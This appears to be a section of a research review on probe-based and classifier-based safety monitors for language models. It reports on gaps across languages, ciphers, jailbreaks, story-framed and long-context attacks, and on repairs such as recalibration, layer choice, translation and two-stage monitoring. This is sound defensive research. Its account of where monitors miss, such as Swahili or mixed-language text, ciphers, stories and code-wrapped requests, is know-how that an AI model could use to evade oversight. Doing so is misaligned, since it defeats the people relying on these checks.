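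Features also did worse on a broader range of attacks. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and tested classifiers on each dataset after training them on the other 17. On Llama-3.1-8B, classifiers using raw activations had an AUROC of 0.996 on test prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on prompts from a new dataset. With features, the AUROC on new datasets was only 0.838. The features came from an earlier layer than the raw activations, but raw activations from that earlier layer worked about as well, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap. Many of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so the AUROC figures compare scores across datasets and would also fall if one dataset's scores shifted.

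Fomin looked for features that depend on a particular dataset by comparing each feature's weight before and after leaving each dataset out. A large proportional drop, such as from 2 to 0.2, suggests that the feature was a shortcut that partly identified the dataset. By this test, between 28% and 44% of the top features were shortcuts. However, *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) notes that Fomin found these shortcuts did not cause the drop in performance on new datasets. Deleting suspicious features therefore may not be enough to make a monitor cover new attacks.

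Results across languages are more mixed. Tillman and Mossing trained probes for harassment and violence on English text and tested them on other languages. Feature probes generalised worse than probes on raw last-token activations that performed equally well in English. But feature probes often did better than raw ones on data similar to their training data, so they did not necessarily perform worse in the other languages. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports F1 scores of 0.794 for features and 0.792 for raw activations at layer 20 when classifying multilingual toxicity with Gemma-2-9B.

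*Qwen-Scope* (2026) tested features as toxicity detectors in 13 languages without training a classifier. It selected up to ten features that were active more often on toxic English text than on clean text, then flagged any text in which at least one was active. The F1 was above 0.90 in English. The same features worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Toxic features from different languages overlapped most in the middle layers, as features in general did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study didn't run an ordinary probe on the same test, so we can't tell whether one would have lost less performance across languages. Choosing new features for each language takes little labelled data. With 10% of the original 4,000 labelled examples per language, the method kept about 99% of its performance.

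### The Rakuten deployment

The main recent result in favour of features comes from a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a monitor that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the monitor with Rakuten, a Japanese company, and so has a commercial interest in its success. For privacy reasons, they trained the monitor on synthetic messages in English and Japanese, then tested it on real ones. The monitor reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which runs alongside the main model.

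The feature probe's recall fell less from synthetic to real messages than that of any other probe the team tested, including probes that learn how to weight tokens. The real messages count as a different variant because they differed from the synthetic ones in format, length and the kinds of personal data they contained. But a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task found the exact boundaries of personal data equally well, and did better than the feature probe when partial matches also counted. On English-only synthetic data, the feature probe had no advantage over a probe on raw activations.

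Goodfire suggests that a small dictionary, with eight features for each number in the activation instead of the more common 32, may have reduced splitting. This is plausible, but features also beat raw activations on Japanese-only synthetic data, where the team used the larger ratio. Another suggested explanation is that Llama handles Japanese poorly. If so, features may be most useful in the languages where ordinary probes are weakest, but the worse English-to-other-language results on GPT-4o are evidence against this as a general rule. Personal data is also easier to define than harmful intent, and a phone number looks much the same in any language.

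Ordinary probes are still the better default for a monitor that has to detect harm in unfamiliar forms, although Kramár and colleagues conclude that changes in the data remain difficult for both probes and language models used as classifiers. The Rakuten result is a good reason to test features as well, especially when the training data are synthetic and the real messages are in several languages.

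Researchers also disagree about what the poor results imply about features. Sam Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, argues that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce classifiers that generalise better. In his view, the experiments mainly test whether a classifier works better when it depends on a few concepts, and a fairer test would let people choose which features the classifier may use, based on their understanding of them. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something similar, with a language model choosing the relevant features. On two of the three tasks they examined, including the one that detects "living room", removing less relevant features raised AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost. The remaining feature for "living room" was relevant, but it still didn't respond to French.

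## Can the probe itself be repaired?

A probe can often be repaired once the developer knows which fault it has. Moving the threshold takes just a few labelled examples, but it corrects only shifted scores. If the probe is missing a direction, reading a different layer or adding training data can supply it. If the probe relies on a surface cue, it needs harmless training examples that contain the same cue. Changing the probe's architecture takes the most work and helps mainly when the probe combines its evidence badly.

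### Moving the threshold

Harmful requests tend to score lower in low-resource languages, so the simplest repair is a separate threshold for each language. Aziz and colleagues tested this with the direction pooled from ten high-resource languages. For each of six low-resource languages, they took a few harmful and harmless examples, chose the threshold with the best F1 on them, and applied it unchanged to the test prompts. One or two examples of each kind often improved F1. The original threshold sometimes fit poorly, especially in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1.

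A few examples can help set the probe's threshold because it is a single number, but the result depends heavily on which examples happen to be drawn. With one harmful and one harmless example, any threshold between their scores gives a perfect F1 on that pair, provided the harmful one scores higher.

Learning a new direction takes far more data than resetting the threshold, so a missing direction is much harder to repair than a shifted score. When Aziz and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction from the same few target-language examples, it usually did worse than the pooled direction with a new threshold. In the toy model, this is because noise swamps the signal when examples are few. Harmful Swahili requests differ from harmless messages by 6 along their own direction before merging, and each activation has 3,584 numbers. With 32 examples of each kind, the noise in the difference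 between the two averages has a length of about √(2 × 3,584/32) = 15, and the resulting probe catches about 46% of harmful Swahili requests at a 1% false-alarm rate. With 300 examples of each kind, it catches about 99%.

F1 is a risky target for a monitor, because the threshold with the best F1 can allow many false alarms. In the toy model's partial-merging case, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, F1 peaks at 0.87 with a threshold of about 1.0. At that threshold, the probe catches 89% of harmful messages but also flags 16% of harmless ones. To be confident of a 1% false-alarm rate, an operator still needs about 300 harmless examples in that language.

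### Ten directions instead of one

Aziz and colleagues also built a probe that can adjust its weights slightly for a new language:

1. For each of the ten high-resource languages, subtract the average harmless activation from the average harmful one, and scale the resulting direction to length 1.
2. Find ten perpendicular axes that span these directions, and describe every activation by its ten coordinates along them.
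3. Combine the high-resource training examples with a few harmful and harmless examples from the target language.
4. Standardise the ten coordinates and train a logistic regression on them, giving harmful and harmless examples equal total weight.
5. Choose a threshold, freeze everything and test on new prompts in the target language.

With ten languages and ten axes, the second step keeps all ten directions, so the finished probe is a weighted sum of them. Training can improve a poor alignment by giving more weight to the directions that also work in Swahili, but it can't supply a missing direction that is perpendicular to all ten.

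Aziz and colleagues write that they choose the threshold on the target-language examples alone, but in their pseudocode they choose it on the combined training set. The difference could matter, because one of their experiments combined 4,000 high-resource examples with 64 from the target language. A threshold chosen on all of them would mostly reflect the high-resource languages.

In all three models, the ten-direction probe beat a random direction calibrated with the same examples, at every number of examples above zero. This shows that the gain doesn't come only from adjusting a threshold. But the random control had only one dimension, so a random ten-dimensional space would have been a fairer comparison.

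The researchers then calibrated the probe on one low-resource language and tested it on the others. The table shows the average F1.

| Model | Tested on the same language | Tested on other low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

In Gemma, examples from one low-resource language were almost as useful for the others, but in Llama they were not. Each language's test set has 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.70, which is higher than Llama's average on other languages. Neither language family nor script explained which pairs worked well, although six languages are too few to show much of a pattern.

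The developer fits the weights and threshold separately for each target language, so the monitor needs a language detector to choose which set to use. A user can defeat the detector by mixing Swahili with English or using unusual spelling. Using one calibration for all low-resource languages would reduce this problem, but these results support doing so only for Gemma.

With 32 target-language examples of each kind, the probe flagged 91% of harmful prompts in the low-resource languages in Gemma, 85% in Qwen2.5 and 68% in Llama. Aziz and colleagues used these flags to decide when to push the model towards refusing, and measured success as the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones. For Llama, a probe calibrated only on high-resource languages was worse than no probe, lowering this difference from 26.6 percentage points to 19.0. With the extra examples, the difference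 rose to 41.5.

They also tested the probes on IndoSafety, a benchmark of harmful prompts in Indonesian and related languages that native speakers wrote or edited. With one calibration example of each kind, the best probes had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of harmless prompts not flagged) of 0.902 in Gemma, 0.893 in Qwen2.5 and 0.713 in Llama. The harmless prompts were still translated everyday instructions, which makes the test easier. Most of the errors involved privacy leaks, misleading information and over-reliance on chatbots. Prompts on these topics contain fewer obviously dangerous words than requests about weapons, so a new threshold may not reduce the probe's dependence on such words.

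### Reading a layer where languages meet

If a probe reads the model before the variants have merged, a developer can move it to a later layer. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, proposed a way to choose the layer without any examples of harm. They take English sentences and their translations, average each sentence's activations over its tokens, and calculate for every layer:

U-Score = average cosine(sentence, its own translation) − average cosine(sentence, translation of a different sentence)

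If the cosine averages 0.8 for matching pairs and 0.6 for mismatched ones, the U-Score is the difference, 0.2. The score subtracts the mismatched average because all of a layer's activations may point in similar directions, which would give even unrelated sentences a high cosine. A high U-Score means that the activation depends more on a sentence's meaning than on its language.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the score averaged over 52 languages and English peaked at layer 57, about 70% of the way through the model. Verma and colleagues then trained a small neural network on that layer to detect harmful prompts. Its accuracy was 73.1% on texts labelled for toxicity in Ukrainian, a language absent from its training data. The same method reached 65.5% at layer 10, 66.4% at layer 75 and 51.2% at the last layer. Layer 57 also did best on the other three datasets in this comparison. However, the researchers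 compared only these four layers, so layer 40 or 50 might have done better. A layer that merges the general meaning of sentences also isn't necessarily the best one for detecting harm.

Besides choosing a layer, Verma and colleagues trained on versions of 2,800 English prompts in 29 natural languages, including English, and eight ciphers. They tested on these and on 24 more languages and 12 more ciphers. Across seven translated benchmarks, accuracy averaged 84.9% overall and 81.9% on the languages and ciphers absent from training. If each language and cipher counts equally, accuracy on the trained ones was about 88%, roughly six percentage points higher than on the new ones. Ciphers make up a larger share of the new ones, which probably explains some of that gap.

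These averages overstate the classifier's accuracy because five of the seven benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. Accuracy on those five is just recall, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%. For the languages and ciphers absent from training, accuracy was 84–87% on the harmful-only benchmarks but 71–73% on the two that include harmless texts.

Ciphers show the same weakness, with accuracy averaging 73.1%, compared with 88.3% in high-resource languages and 85.6% in low-resource ones. One of the older guard models scored 83.2% on ciphers, possibly because it flags text that it can't read. The repair depends on the model representing the variants similarly in at least one layer. The U-Score was much lower for ciphers at every depth, so no layer would have contained much shared meaning for a probe to detect.

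Aziz and colleagues trained this neural network classifier on their own high-resource data and gave it the same target-language examples as their simpler ten-direction probe. The ten-direction probe did about as well or better, particularly in Qwen2.5. With a reasonable layer and reasonable examples, a neural network may not add much.

Reading a later layer adds almost no computation, because the model runs every layer anyway. The flag arrives slightly later, but the main drawback is that information can fade in late layers, as *Minionese* found for Yoruba and Zulu. The layer that works best for most languages may therefore work poorly for the languages where the probe most needs improvement.

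Later layers still contain the earlier language-specific directions, so a probe trained only in English will still put some weight on the English direction. Training on more languages reduces that weight, as in the toy model after merging, so the developer needs varied training data as well as the right layer.

### Wider training data and better pooling

The most detailed public test of both approaches comes from Google, where Kramár and colleagues trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their training data covered short prompts and multi-turn conversations, including harmless security questions that resemble attack requests. These questions help keep a probe from relying on surface cues, because technical vocabulary alone doesn't distinguish them from real attack requests.

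The study then tested the probes on three variants absent from the training data. The first placed an attack request among the files of large software projects, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The second applied known jailbreaks to attack requests. In the third, another Gemini model rewrote each request as part of a story. The study did not test languages separately.

A linear probe that averages its token scores did badly on long prompts, as one would expect, since averaging dilutes the scores of a few harmful tokens. An attention probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, then gives each token a score and a weight. The weight is the exponential of a second learned score, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens. The attention probe works well on short prompts but still fails on very long ones. For example, if the second score is 6 for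 one harmful token and 0 for every other token, the harmful token gets 29% of the weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.04% in one of 900,000.

Kramár and colleagues solved this by averaging with weights within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest result. In the example, the harmful token gets 98% of the weight in its window, however long the prompt is. The table compares this "rolling" probe with others. The first four columns of figures show the share of attacks missed, and the last two show the share of harmless prompts flagged.

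| Classifier | Long prompts | Several turns | Jailbreaks | Stories | Harmless security conversations | Harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% | 8% | <1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 2% | 5% | 3% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Attention | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% | 3% | 0% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1% | 29% | 3% | 36% | 5% | 1% |
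| Rolling attention | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% | 11% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% | 20% | <1% |

For long prompts, either repair was enough on its own. Training the attention probe on long prompts cut its misses from 88% to 1%. The rolling probe, which combines token scores in a better way, missed 3% without training on any long prompts. It was also much cheaper, since training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, largely because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory.

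Neither repair solved the other problems. The rolling probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those hidden in stories. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data reduced its misses on stories only from 43% to 36%. New training data mainly helped with the variant it represented. Misses on multi-turn attacks may have remained common because the training set included only 41 such attacks, compared with 1,928 short ones.

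Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data. Their results fit this conclusion but don't fully test it. The researchers compared many architectures on the same data, but added a new kind of data to the same architecture in only one case. We therefore don't know how much the misses on stories would fall if the training data were more varied.

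The researchers trained each architecture from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data, but another version often did much better on the test data. The validation data contained only short prompts, so it couldn't show which version would work best on the other variants. Choosing a better architecture helped far more than choosing a better starting point. The researchers also ran an automated search that used a language model to try about 2,500 architectures. The ones they selected do something similar to taking a maximum over tokens, which the search found independently.

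### Combining layers

If variants merge at different depths, a probe that reads several layers is more likely to find the right layer. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) tested such probes on nine open models and seven safety benchmarks. At each layer, it measured how far a prompt's final-token activation lay towards the safe or unsafe side, using its distance from the average safe and unsafe activations, its similarity to nearby training examples, and logistic regression.

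They then summarised how each measure changed across the model's layers. For example, in a four-layer model where negative scores mean unsafe, a prompt that scored 2, 1, −1 and −3 would have a final value of −3 and be on the unsafe side in half the layers. A second logistic regression combined 39 such summaries into one decision. Most of the useful information came from which side the prompt was on and how far, while the changes between layers added almost nothing to AUROC.

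Combining layers helped more on unfamiliar data. When the test prompts came from the same seven benchmarks as the training prompts, it raised AUROC from 0.941 for the best single layer to 0.955. When Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh, average AUROC rose from 0.842 to 0.898. A single layer chosen on the training benchmarks may be the wrong one for a new benchmark. But the benchmarks differ in phrasing, subject and labelling, so the experiment doesn't show that the probe found variants merging at different depths.

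The gain didn't come from more complicated summaries. A simple combination of mean-difference scores from all layers had an AUROC of 0.911 on familiar data, worse than the best single layer. On the held-out benchmarks it reached 0.889, the same as a combination of logistic regression scores. A developer worried about new variants would have chosen the wrong method by relying on results from familiar data.

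The mean-based measure did even better on the three hardest benchmarks, which contain more realistic prompts. The table shows results when each of these benchmarks was absent from the training data.

| Measures used at each layer | AUROC | Recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class averages | 0.837 | 37.5% |
| Logistic regression | 0.825 | 33.8% |
| All three measures | 0.821 | 29.1% |

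Sim and Park explain this by measuring how far apart safe and unsafe prompts were, relative to their spread, before and after the change of benchmark. With logistic regression, the separation on the hardest new benchmarks was only 31% of its training value, compared with about 95% for distances from the averages. Much of this difference may be ordinary overfitting, since logistic regression is fitted to separate its training examples as well as possible. The separations on the new benchmarks were fairly close, at 0.85 and 0.96. These results therefore modestly favor using averages, but their recall of 37.5% would still leave most unsafe prompts unflagged.

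### Probes with curved boundaries

A single linear probe covers many unmerged variants poorly. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms that multiply parts of the activation together. Up to the second order, their score is

score = b + w·z + Σ λᵣ(uᵣ·z)²

Here z is the average activation over the prompt's tokens, each uᵣ is a learned direction, and λᵣ is its learned weight. Higher orders use cubes, fourth powers and fifth powers. The developer trains one order at a time and keeps the earlier terms fixed, so a monitor can stop after the linear part when a prompt is clearly harmful or harmless.

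In the toy model with ten unmerged variants in the training data, a probe that sums the squares of the activation along all ten directions would catch about 98% of each variant at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 33% for the best linear probe. Squaring makes a large value along one direction count for more than small amounts of noise along the others. But the probe would catch only 1% of an eleventh variant with its own direction, because that variant would add nothing to any of the squares.

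Results on real models are much less dramatic. Oldfield and colleagues trained their probes on WildGuardMix, a large dataset with many prompts designed to evade safeguards. The table shows F1 for a linear probe and for a probe with all five orders. The validation prompts are a random part of the original training set, and the test prompts are a separate set.

| Model | Linear, validation | Fifth order, validation | Linear, test | Fifth order, test |
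|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

Every probe lost about 9 to 13 points between the validation and test prompts, which suggests that the two sets differ. The extra terms did little to reduce this loss. In Qwen3-30B, they added 1.9 points on the validation prompts but almost nothing on the test prompts, because they had fit patterns that mattered less in the test prompts. Curved boundaries may still be worthwhile when a developer has examples of many separate variants, but these figures give little reason to expect them to detect new variants any better.

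### Variants that nobody listed

Verma and colleagues tested their classifier on a kind of variant that developers could easily overlook. They hid requests in Python code, as a list, a stack or a string, and used a version of the classifier trained only on English. Its accuracy was close to 50%, no better than guessing, but rose to nearly 100% after fewer than five examples.

Such a quick recovery suggests that the activations already separated the two groups and that the original scores had shifted. The recovery could also come from a surface cue, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets. Either way, the repair was easy only because the researchers knew about the format and had examples of it. A developer who had tested the classifier only on ordinary English would have had no reason to collect those examples.

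Making the monitor more sensitive, so that even weak signs of an unknown variant raise a flag, can also produce many false alarms. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested took the highest token score for each of several learned measures and added these scores together. It missed none of the attacks in long prompts, 1% of the jailbreaks and 4% of the attacks hidden in stories, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts and 70% of harmless conversations about security.

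## How can a probe's gaps be found and covered by other checks?

A developer can fix only the gaps that testing reveals, and some will remain after any fix. Another monitor can catch requests the probe misses, as long as it doesn't miss the same ones.

### A test that reveals missed variants

If a probe catches 90% of English requests and 60% of Swahili ones, the Swahili requests may simply have been harder. A useful test therefore puts the same requests into every variant:

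1. Write a set of harmful requests, and for each one a harmless request on the same topic with similar wording.
2. Put every pair into every variant. Ask people who read that variant to check that the harmful request is still harmful and the other is still harmless.
3. Train the probe with one variant left out, then test it on that variant, using requests that didn't appear in training in any form. Repeat this for each variant.
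4. Report the AUROC within each variant and the recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, and lead with the worst variant instead of the average.

Testing a probe on a variant left out of its training is useful because nobody can list every form that users will invent. However, the result only predicts recall on forms that resemble the omitted one. A developer concerned about unfamiliar languages should leave out whole language families, because a probe trained on Spanish may do well on Portuguese but still fail on Amharic.

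It also helps to report recall at both the current threshold and one reset on harmless examples of the variant. If recall is good only at the reset threshold, the scores have shifted, as they often do between datasets.

Some datasets already follow parts of this design. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data in which every harmful subcategory has harmless counterparts with the same topic and vocabulary. Each of its 46 languages appears in both harmful and harmless examples, because a classifier may learn to treat a language itself as a warning sign if most of its training examples in that language are attacks.

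*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoided translation errors by generating requests directly in 13 language settings, none of them low-resource, based on local regulations. Its simplest pairs of requests differ only by a small edit that reverses the intent. Because each language has its own requests, a lower score in Turkish than in Dutch could mean that the Turkish requests are harder. Translated requests are therefore better for comparing variants, but locally written ones are better for checking whether a monitor works on what people actually write.

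*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* includes a control that probe developers could copy. The researchers translated only the user's instruction, so any change in a guard's verdict came from the instruction. They also tested a version that changed only the spacing, to measure how often a trivial edit changes the verdict. One guard changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the instruction was in Swahili, compared with about 1.6% when only the spacing differed. A spacing control would be especially informative for a last-token probe, since an extra space can change which token comes last.

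### How many examples each variant needs

The earlier calculation for false alarms also works for misses. If the probe flags all n harmful examples of a variant, the 95% upper bound p on its miss rate is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the probe catches all 60 test examples of a variant, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses at most 5% of that variant. With ten examples and no misses, the upper bound is 26%. If the probe misses three of the 60, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the upper bound is about 12%.

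The 60 harmful examples support a conclusion about only one variant, so testing 20 variants takes 1,200. Each variant also needs about 300 harmless examples to confirm a 1% false-alarm rate.

The examples must also be independent. Ten rewordings of each of six requests are not 60 independent examples. The agent-guard benchmark contains 1,220 steps but only 58 user instructions. A guard called TS-Guard blocked 12% of the steps for one of those instructions, and 92% after the instruction was translated into Turkish. A developer who counted those steps as independent examples would be far too confident about how the guard behaves in Turkish.

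The worst variant in a test will look bad partly by chance. If a probe truly misses 10% of every variant, and a developer tests 20 variants with 60 examples each, the worst one will typically have 10 or 11 misses, or about 18%. Retesting that variant on new examples will show how much of the gap is real.

Wrong labels also limit how accurately a probe's gaps can be measured. In *BabelSafe*, human annotators agreed with the dataset's labels 81.6% of the time on average. With that much disagreement, a measured miss rate of 5% could come entirely from requests that aren't harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes most of its apparent misses to mislabelled test prompts. Its developers have an interest in that conclusion, but the possibility of mislabelling is a good reason to read the misses before retraining.

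### Two ways to get a misleadingly good result

Harmless examples that are easy to tell apart from harmful ones can make a probe look good even when the language model has no representation of harm. Maruyama and Pace showed this with 39 versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, saved at points from the start of training through the finished chat model. For each version, they computed mean-difference directions for seven kinds of harm, using harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca.

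AUROC was already about 0.9 near the start of training. A network with random weights can't represent harm, but its activations still differ between words, so a probe can separate two datasets with different vocabulary. When a language model rewrote the test prompts with new words, early AUROC fell to about 0.6 to 0.8 for some kinds of harm but stayed near its maximum for violence and privacy.

Early AUROC was close to chance only on the prompts that Wang, Wei and colleagues made by replacing the harmful part and keeping the sentence structure. It rose again when the harmless prompts were paraphrases, because paraphrasing gave them a distinct style.

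A developer can quickly check the test set for surface cues by training the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If that probe's AUROC is well above 0.5, the test set contains such cues. An AUROC near 0.5 is less conclusive, because a trained model represents some cues, such as topic, that a random network doesn't.

In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that every harmful prompt in AdvBench ended with punctuation, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts. A classifier that used only final punctuation to separate the two sets had an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed that punctuation before training any probes.

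The same study shows that probes with similar AUROCs can differ substantially in recall at low false-alarm rates. It tested probes on 12 small models from four families, each probe trained on 100 harmful and 100 harmless English prompts. The best kind of probe had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Mean-difference probes had an AUROC of 0.975 but caught only 70.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

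The gap was much larger in Gemma-3. A mean-difference probe trained on the chat model caught 75.1% of harmful prompts. A probe trained on the base model and applied to the chat model caught 17.5%, although its AUROC was 0.922.

Text classifiers have the same problem. ShieldGemma, a classifier with nine billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 but a recall of 30.4%. The toy model's formula would predict a recall of about 44% from that AUROC. Developers therefore can't reliably calculate recall from the AUROC and have to measure it at the chosen false-alarm rate.

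### Translating before classifying

If the probe has no weight on the Swahili direction, a developer can translate the message into English before passing it to a classifier. This helps even when the monitored model hasn't merged its representations of the two languages, because the classifier receives only English.

*Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on toxic comments in 17 languages. It compared translation with classifiers that read the original language but had been trained on a different source of text, as is usual when a language has little labelled data. Translation gave a higher AUROC in 13 of the 16 languages where this comparison was possible. The table shows some of the results.

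| Language | AUROC, original text | AUROC, translated into English |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Thai | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Telugu | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Hebrew | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Hindi | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | 0.89 |

The count of 13 overstates the benefit of translation. In four of those languages (Telugu, Tamil, Kannada and Malayalam), translation did better but was still worse than chance, with an AUROC below 0.5. Bell and colleagues also used the test results to choose the best combination of translator and classifier for each language, and translation offered more combinations to choose from. But translation still did better in 12 of the 16 languages when they used the same classifier throughout.

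Translation outperformed a classifier trained on original-language text from the same source in only three of seven languages. A developer with good labelled data in a language is therefore probably better off training a classifier on that data than translating.

With fixed classifiers, translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translations. But probes most need help in the languages that translation systems handle worst. If the translator drops the harmful phrase or replaces a slur with a neutral word, no English classifier can recover the lost content.

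Poor translation may not explain all the failures, though. Hindi was among the five Indian languages with an AUROC below 0.5, even though it has far more web text than the other four. Amharic, which had the least web text of all, reached 0.99 after translation. The data for the five Indian languages all came from one dataset, whose definition of abuse may differ from the classifiers'.

Translation models can also refuse to translate. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes declined to translate toxic comments, most often in Thai, so the classifier never received them. Fine-tuning the model for translation reduced refusals in every language, but it improved detection mainly in high-resource ones. An operator could also flag messages that the model refuses to translate.

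### Text classifiers trained in many languages

A separate language model can also classify the original text, if its training covers enough languages. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained such classifiers on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About three-quarters were machine translations of English safety data, and the rest were real conversations between people and chatbots. On their own test of harmful requests, the best version had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for Llama Guard 3, Meta's widely used classifier.

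The results on other benchmarks show a gap between English and other languages:

| Benchmark | F1 in English | F1 in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail (harmful requests) | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| RTP-LX (toxic prompts) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| OpenAI Moderation, machine-translated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| XSafety (mixed safety issues) | 0.72 | 0.35 |

Every classifier in the comparison scored below 0.45 on the non-English part of XSafety. Other models generated the labels for that benchmark and for MultiJail, so the labels may explain some of these low scores.

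PolyGuard was trained on 17 languages, which don't include Swahili or Amharic, but training on a language didn't guarantee good recall in it. PolyGuard caught only 46% of toxic tweets in Thai, one of the 17, compared with 65% of toxic texts in Ukrainian, which isn't one of them. Mixing languages within a prompt also lowered its F1, from 0.94 to 0.89 on one benchmark.

Several newer classifiers do better. *SingGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.88 on the PolyGuard test and 0.89 on RTP-LX. The RTP-LX result matters more because other classifiers score much lower there. Qwen3Guard-8B, for example, scored 0.84 on the PolyGuard test but 0.52 on RTP-LX. For model responses, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 0.83 across the 17 languages, compared with 0.74 for PolyGuard, though HaloGuard's model is only about a ninth of the size.

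However, *PGuard* (2026) ranks PolyGuard, a separate text classifier, first for requests among the classifiers it compares, with an F1 of 0.869. The best guard attached to the monitored model itself scored 0.835, so the separate classifier had a modest advantage across several languages.

Results for individual languages are more informative than these averages. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.89 for English requests and a mean of 0.88 for ten Indian languages, which suggests that targeted training can nearly close the gap. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two classifiers with human judgements of 50 responses per language. Qwen Guard's labels matched the human judgements for 100% of the Korean responses, 86% of the Bengali and Telugu ones, and 70% of the Swahili ones. Gemma Guard's matched for 88% of the Korean responses and 64% of the Swahili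 ones.

With 50 responses, the 70% figure is uncertain by more than ten points either way. The human judges read Korean translations, which may account for some of the disagreement. Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a multilingual classifier will cover a probe's gap in Swahili.

Larger models seem to depend less on language. In the agent-guard tests, recall fell significantly after translation only in guards with fewer than ten billion parameters, and the largest drop was 7.4 percentage points, in Amharic. Open guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps instead. Gemini 3.8 Flash's results didn't change with language, but it also gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the user's request. It apparently judged the agent's actions without using the request, so the result doesn't show that it detects harmful requests equally well in every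 language.

### Two-stage monitoring

Running a large classifier on every message is expensive, so developers often use a probe to decide which messages it reads. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this arrangement in 2025. A cheap first stage treated every prompt below its threshold as harmless and passed the rest to a classifier as large as the monitored model. The cost is

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

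where f is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the monitored model, the second stage costs 100%, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. In their tests, two stages cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of performance. Sometimes two stages even did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first stage screened out harmless prompts that the large one would have flagged.

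Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the 2026 version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then flags conversations using a weighted average of the two scores. It would have refused 0.05% of traffic, with about a fortieth of the compute needed to run their earlier classifier on every conversation.

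Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the system and found one serious vulnerability. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. Because the new rate is based on a single vulnerability, the true rate could be as high as 0.028, so the improvement in robustness is less certain than the reduction in computation. The tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the published results aren't broken down by language.

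The probe can use a much lower threshold in this arrangement than it could on its own, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. The lower threshold helps when a variant's scores are low but still informative, but it hardly helps when the probe is missing the variant's direction, because most of those requests never reach the second stage. The table applies this to the toy model's Swahili requests. It assumes that the second stage catches 90% of the harmful requests it receives, regardless of their probe score, and that the probe passes on 5.5% of harmless traffic.

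| Swahili requests | Share the probe passes on | Caught by two stages | Caught if both read everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, before merging | 5.5% | 5% | 90% |
| Case B, after merging | 97% | 88% | 99% |
| Case C, partial merging | 73% | 66% | 95% |

In the last column, either monitor can raise a flag, and the probe uses its original threshold, which has a 1% false alarm rate. This setup produces more false alarms because it includes those from both monitors. The second stage also uses about 18 times as much compute, because it reads all traffic instead of 5.5%.

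An operator can get some of this benefit more cheaply by sending some messages to the second stage regardless of the probe's score. If 2% of messages are in languages where the probe failed its tests, sending all of those messages raises the second stage's cost by about 36%. The operator can also send a small random sample of unflagged messages, which will catch few attacks but may reveal a gap nobody thought to test for.

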